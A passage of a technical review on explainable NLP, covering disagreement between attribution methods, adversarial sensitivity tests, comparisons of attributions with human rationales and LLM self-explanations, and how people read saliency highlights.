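In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six attribution methods to an LSTM that sorted news into four topics. They compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, the two rankings had the same word in fewer than 10% of these 11 positions. Plain gradients and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words when order was ignored. Across all words, rank correlations were 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods, and 0.2 to 0.4 between SHAP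 and the others.

Attribution methods also disagree on models other than classifiers. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) studied models that summarize news articles and found no rank correlation above 0.44 between any two methods. LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.17.

### What disagreement can prove

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, so their near-zero agreement on DistilBERT means that at least one of them approximated those values poorly. Comparing both with exact Shapley values on very short texts would help show which.

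Most pairs of methods are designed to estimate different quantities. In the example from Bastings and colleagues described at the start, the gradient norm ranked "eastwood" highest, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. The gradient norm has no sign, but the other three methods give signed scores. If the lowest scores were large and negative, the gradient norm, gradient times input and LIME may all have indicated that the name mattered a great deal, with the last two also indicating that it counted against the label. If the lowest scores were near zero, the conflict is more serious. Either way, the rankings can't all correctly answer the developer's question of whether the classifier associated the name with a label.

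*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) proposes stating exactly what an attribution explains, including which tokens can receive credit, which output is under study and how it is scored. Its main example is a language model that writes a word not found in its source document. An attribution may divide the credit between the prompt and the words the model has already written, so someone who reads it as an account of the prompt alone will misinterpret it. Readers can make the same mistake when a language model writes out its reasoning before giving a label.

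A majority vote among methods is weak evidence because the methods are not independent. If five independent methods were each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority would be right 84% of the time. If three of the five always gave the same answer, they would decide every vote, and the majority would be right only 70% of the time. Four of the six methods that Krishna and colleagues used were based on gradients, and these correlated more strongly with each other than with the other two. Methods also measure different things, so the majority may not measure what the reader wants to know. For the two redundant words of praise, plain gradients, gradient times input and leave-one-out would outvote integrated gradients and Shapley values, and the words would score zero even though removing both has an effect.

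Practitioners often have no principled way to choose between attribution methods that disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. In a separate survey, 14 people said they encountered them at work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules such as using a favorite method, five had no way of deciding, and only two suggested measuring something such as fidelity to the model.

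### Small changes in wording

Another common expectation is that similar texts with the same label should have similar explanations. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, searched for small changes that alter the scores as much as possible but keep the predicted class. These are three of their examples:

| Text and change | Probability of the class, before and after | Correlation of the scores |
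|---|---|---|
| "press the delete key" became "hit the delete key" | 0.99, 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Sports news: "week" became "playoffs", "streak" became "steelers", and one number changed | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Technology news: "introduce a chip" became "launch a specification" | 0.78, 0.95 | 0.27 |

A user who saw both versions would get two almost unrelated explanations for what looks like the same decision. Because the researchers searched for the worst cases, these correlations don't show how much ordinary rewording would change the scores. The first text is also so short that a change in one or two scores can change the correlation a lot.

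The sports example shows why some of the change may be legitimate. "Playoffs" and "steelers" (a football team) are strong clues to the topic, and a classifier that sees them may rely less on other words. A faithful method should then change its scores, even though the label is the same. To tell this apart from an error, researchers would have to measure how removing words affects the classifier's output in both versions, and check whether those effects changed along with the scores.

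Developers can also deliberately alter a model's gradients while leaving nearly all its predictions unchanged, as Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*.

### Adversarial changes as a test of faithfulness

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, turn the expectation around. They use adversarial examples, which are texts with small changes that cause the classifier to give a different label. Since the label changed, they argue, the model's reasoning must have changed too, and a faithful method should give clearly different scores. They measure the distance between the two rankings as

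$$d = \frac{1 - \tau}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is a version of Kendall's correlation that can handle texts with different tokens. The distance is 0 for identical rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for reversed ones. They call its average over many pairs adversarial sensitivity, and present a high value as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

The table gives their results for BERT on SST-2, with comprehensiveness from an ordinary deletion test for comparison. Higher is better in every column. Changes to names and numbers rarely altered the label, so the last column is based on few texts.

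| Method | Comprehensiveness | Changed words | Changed spelling | Changed names or numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied by the input | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
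| Plain gradients | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

LIME and SHAP did well on both the sensitivity and comprehensiveness tests. Gradient times input had high sensitivity but low comprehensiveness, while plain gradients had the lowest sensitivity and middling comprehensiveness.

These rankings may depend more on whether a method's scores are signed than on how faithful they are. Suppose "superb" adds 2 to a classifier's logit for "positive", "clever" adds 1 and "slow" subtracts 1. Someone replaces "superb" with a rare synonym that the classifier misreads as −2. The logit falls from 2 to −2 and the label becomes "negative". The method now scores each word by its contribution to "negative", so the score of "clever" goes from 1 to −1 and that of "slow" from −1 to 1, although the classifier treats both words as before. In a longer text, every unchanged word's score would also reverse, and the distance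 would approach 1. Unsigned scores, such as gradient norms, would hardly change.

The results fit this explanation. Many of the distances are well above 0.5, which means the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions. LIME's sensitivity was lower, at 0.54 to 0.68, for news with four topics, where a change of label does not just reverse every score. Random scores would get about 0.5, far more than plain gradients, so failing this test doesn't show that a method is less informative than chance. Explaining the same class in both texts would remove the effect of the sign. The test could then check whether scores changed for the words whose measured effects had changed.

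## Human comparisons: highlights against people's reasons and readings

Many text datasets come with rationales, the words that people marked as their reasons for a label. Researchers often evaluate an attribution method by how well its top words match the marked words. This comparison is easy to make, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Why people's reasons are a weak yardstick

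The newsgroup classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". People explaining why a message belongs to "atheism" would mark words about religion, and hardly anyone would mark the header words. A faithful explanation of this classifier would therefore match people's marks poorly, while a method that always highlighted religious words would match them well and hide the classifier's reliance on headers. Agreement with people is good evidence of accuracy only if the classifier uses the words that people use, and developers want attributions to help them find out whether it does.

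Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgments or rationales in any test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They add that a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. A rationale gives reasons for the correct label, so it can't be used to judge an explanation of a wrong prediction.

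People's stated reasons may not even explain their own decisions. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for their choices after someone had secretly manipulated the outcomes.

Attribution methods can pick out words that affect a model's predictions but agree poorly with the words people mark. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, applied Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients to two transformers, BERT and BART, which classified sentence pairs and checked claims against evidence. Masking the top-ranked words always changed the predictions more often than masking random words, but the same rankings often matched people's marks less well than random words did.

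Highlights made of linked pairs of phrases matched annotators' marks better, but masking them changed fewer predictions. The comparison with annotators favors this kind of highlight because they had marked phrases that connect the two texts. Some of the highlighted words were prepositions, and Sun does not settle whether the models or the attribution methods were responsible.

### Reasons from people, language models and attribution methods

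A large language model can classify a text and then name the words that led to its answer. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2026) compared these self-explanations with people's rationales and with two post-hoc methods, LRP and gradient times input. They used four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral.

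The models classified movie-review sentences, looked for signs of forced labor in news articles, and checked claims about climate change against statements from Wikipedia. Brandl and Eberle generally compared reasons only where the model had answered correctly, so the results provide little evidence about explanations of mistakes.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

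$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of words on which two markings agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model each mark four words in a 20-word sentence and have two in common. They agree on 16 of the 20 words, or 0.80, but chance alone would give 0.68, so kappa is 0.375.

| Task | Average tokens per text | Agreement between people and models |
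|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (English) | 21 | Mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labor: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labor: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Forced labor: abusive conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labor: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

Agreement was higher where the evidence consisted of obvious keywords, such as "hours" for overtime. It also depended on how much people agreed with each other. For the climate claims, kappa between the human annotators was only 0.36, so even a model that chose exactly the same words as one annotator would not have scored much higher. Agreement did not correspond to accuracy either. On the forced-labor articles, Gemma was among the models that agreed most with people but was the least accurate classifier on average.

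Leaving out the climate claims, Brandl and Eberle then masked the words from each source and measured the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and the alternative. Masking the self-explanations reduced the gap fastest, especially over the first 5 to 10% of tokens. People's rationales had a similar or weaker effect. LRP had a weaker effect than both, and gradient times input had the weakest.

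This comparison favors the self-explanations and the human rationales. Both are unordered sets of words, so Brandl and Eberle ordered them with a search, masking whichever words reduced the gap most at each step. For LRP and gradient times input, they kept each method's own order. When they masked the self-explanations in random order, the early drop was much smaller. As with the search methods of Hase and colleagues, part of the high score comes from optimizing the measure. A fairer test would apply the same search to LRP's top words.

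The results also don't show that the models have access to how they reached their answers. Masking people's rationales reduced the gap too, although the annotators had no access to the models. A language model could likewise pick words that seem like good reasons from the review alone, and do well on the test because its answer had relied on similar words.

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, reached the opposite conclusion, favoring SHAP over explanations from large language models. Their models rated the quality of teachers' feedback in classroom transcripts from 1 to 7. They used SHAP to find the ten sentences that most influenced fine-tuned BERT-type models, and asked nine large language models to name ten sentences each. SHAP's list and a language model's list typically shared only one or two sentences. Removing SHAP's sentences changed the fine-tuned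 models' ratings much more than removing the language models' choices.

But SHAP had analyzed those fine-tuned models, and the language models had no access to them. When Bueno and colleagues tested each explanation on the model it was meant to explain, the largest average change per removed sentence was 0.033 points for SHAP (on BERT) and 0.039 for a self-explanation (by the largest Qwen3 model). The fine-tuned models were also no more accurate than a constant guess. Neither study shows that either kind of explanation is generally more faithful.

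### Formatting tokens

In the forced-labor articles, LRP favored different kinds of tokens from those that people and models chose. Brandl and Eberle took the top 5% of tokens from each source and counted how many were formatting tokens. These are the percentages for "abuse of vulnerability":

| Model | People's rationales | Self-explanations | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
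| Mistral | 2.4 | 1.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 6.2 |

The figures for physical and sexual violence were almost the same. LRP's top tokens also included the names of news agencies, a photographer's name and pieces of web addresses. Many of the highest-scoring tokens were not part of the article, such as the marker for the start of the text. People could not have marked those tokens, so some of the disagreement was inevitable.

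Formatting tokens make up about 12% of the articles. Relative to that share, LRP overrepresented them for every model except Gemma, while people and self-explanations underrepresented them for all four.

A high score on a formatting token may accurately reflect what the model uses. Brandl and Eberle note that models need these tokens for their internal processing. Im and colleagues found that internal states at punctuation and whitespace positions carried information that affected the answer.

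However, a start marker that appears in every prompt can't by itself explain why one article gets a "yes" and another a "no". LRP divides up the whole output, including any part that would be the same for every article, so the marker's score could be a correct share of the output and still be useless to someone who wants to know what in the article mattered. Integrated gradients would give the marker a score of zero if the baseline kept the marker and replaced only the article, because the marker's embedding would not change along the path.

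The name of a news agency is different because it varies between articles and could be a shortcut. The models were not trained on this dataset's labels, so they are unlikely to have learned a shortcut specific to it, but they could have learned an association elsewhere. Researchers could test this by masking only the agency names and comparing the effect with that of masking the same number of random tokens. If the effect were no larger, the names' high scores would be wrong as estimates of the effect of removing them.

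### How readers interpret highlights

Readers still have to interpret a score, even when it is correct. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked 50 crowdworkers to look at 150 short review sentences with words shaded in red. The workers rated how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

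The shades were random, so a word's length or meaning had no systematic connection with its score. If two equally shaded words got different ratings because one was longer, the difference had to come from the reader. Schuff and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the influence of each factor from the habits of individual raters. The shade had by far the largest effect, but several other factors mattered:

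- **Word length:** ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, then fell.
- **Sentence length:** words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- **Repeated exposure:** ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.
- **Sentiment:** strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their shade alone would predict.

The raters' comments help explain the effect of sentiment. One worker gave a red period a 3 because it was unclear why a period would be important. The worker may have read the highlight correctly but reasonably doubted the explanation, since random highlights often make no sense. Doubt is less likely to explain the effect of word length. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the cause is the larger colored area of longer words.

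A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and repeated exposure. A third study, with 60 people, used real integrated-gradients scores. It confirmed the effect of word length but found no significant effect of sentence length or repeated exposure on the ratings of ordinary highlights.

Neighboring words can also change how people read a score. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 150 Wikipedia sentences. The analysis covered 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores. The effects of word length and repeated exposure appeared again in both groups, but the effect of sentence length did not.

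With random scores, the darker a neighbor outside the word's phrase was, the less important people rated the word. Within a phrase, the word on the left had the opposite effect, so a dark "New" would make a moderately shaded "York" seem more important. With SHAP scores, only the word on the right within the same phrase had a significant effect, and whether it raised or lowered the rating depended on the rated word's own score. The results support the claim that neighbors affect a word's rating, but they don't establish a general rule for predicting how.

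An accurate score can therefore leave a reader with an inaccurate belief about the model. Suppose a classifier depends on a comma, and a faithful method shades that comma dark red. The reader may underestimate its importance because the shaded area is tiny and a comma seems unlikely to matter. Punctuation and formatting shortcuts are especially easy to dismiss this way.

### Changing the display

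Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in their third study. Each person saw 50 sentences with ordinary highlights, 50 with corrected colors and 50 with bar charts. For the color correction, they used the results of the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened those words accordingly. The bar charts showed each score as a bar in a separate area, so long words no longer got more color.

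The bar charts almost completely removed the effect of word length. The color correction replaced it with a different effect of word length that was equally distorting. Schuff and colleagues count it as a success that ratings no longer changed during the study with corrected colors, but this is weak evidence for the correction because the change was not significant with ordinary highlights either. Neither display removed most of the other distortions.

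Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should show scores word by word. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) offers some support for using larger units, although the reader in its experiment was a language model. The reader was given a passage, a question and another model's answer, and had to predict that model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Identifying the word that had mattered most for the first answer changed the reader's accuracy by −1.1 to 0.6 percentage points, depending on the model being predicted, while identifying the sentence that had mattered most raised it by 10 to 17 points.

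The word scores may still have been accurate, because a word that decides one answer may not matter for the next question. The experiment also can't show whether people would benefit in the same way.
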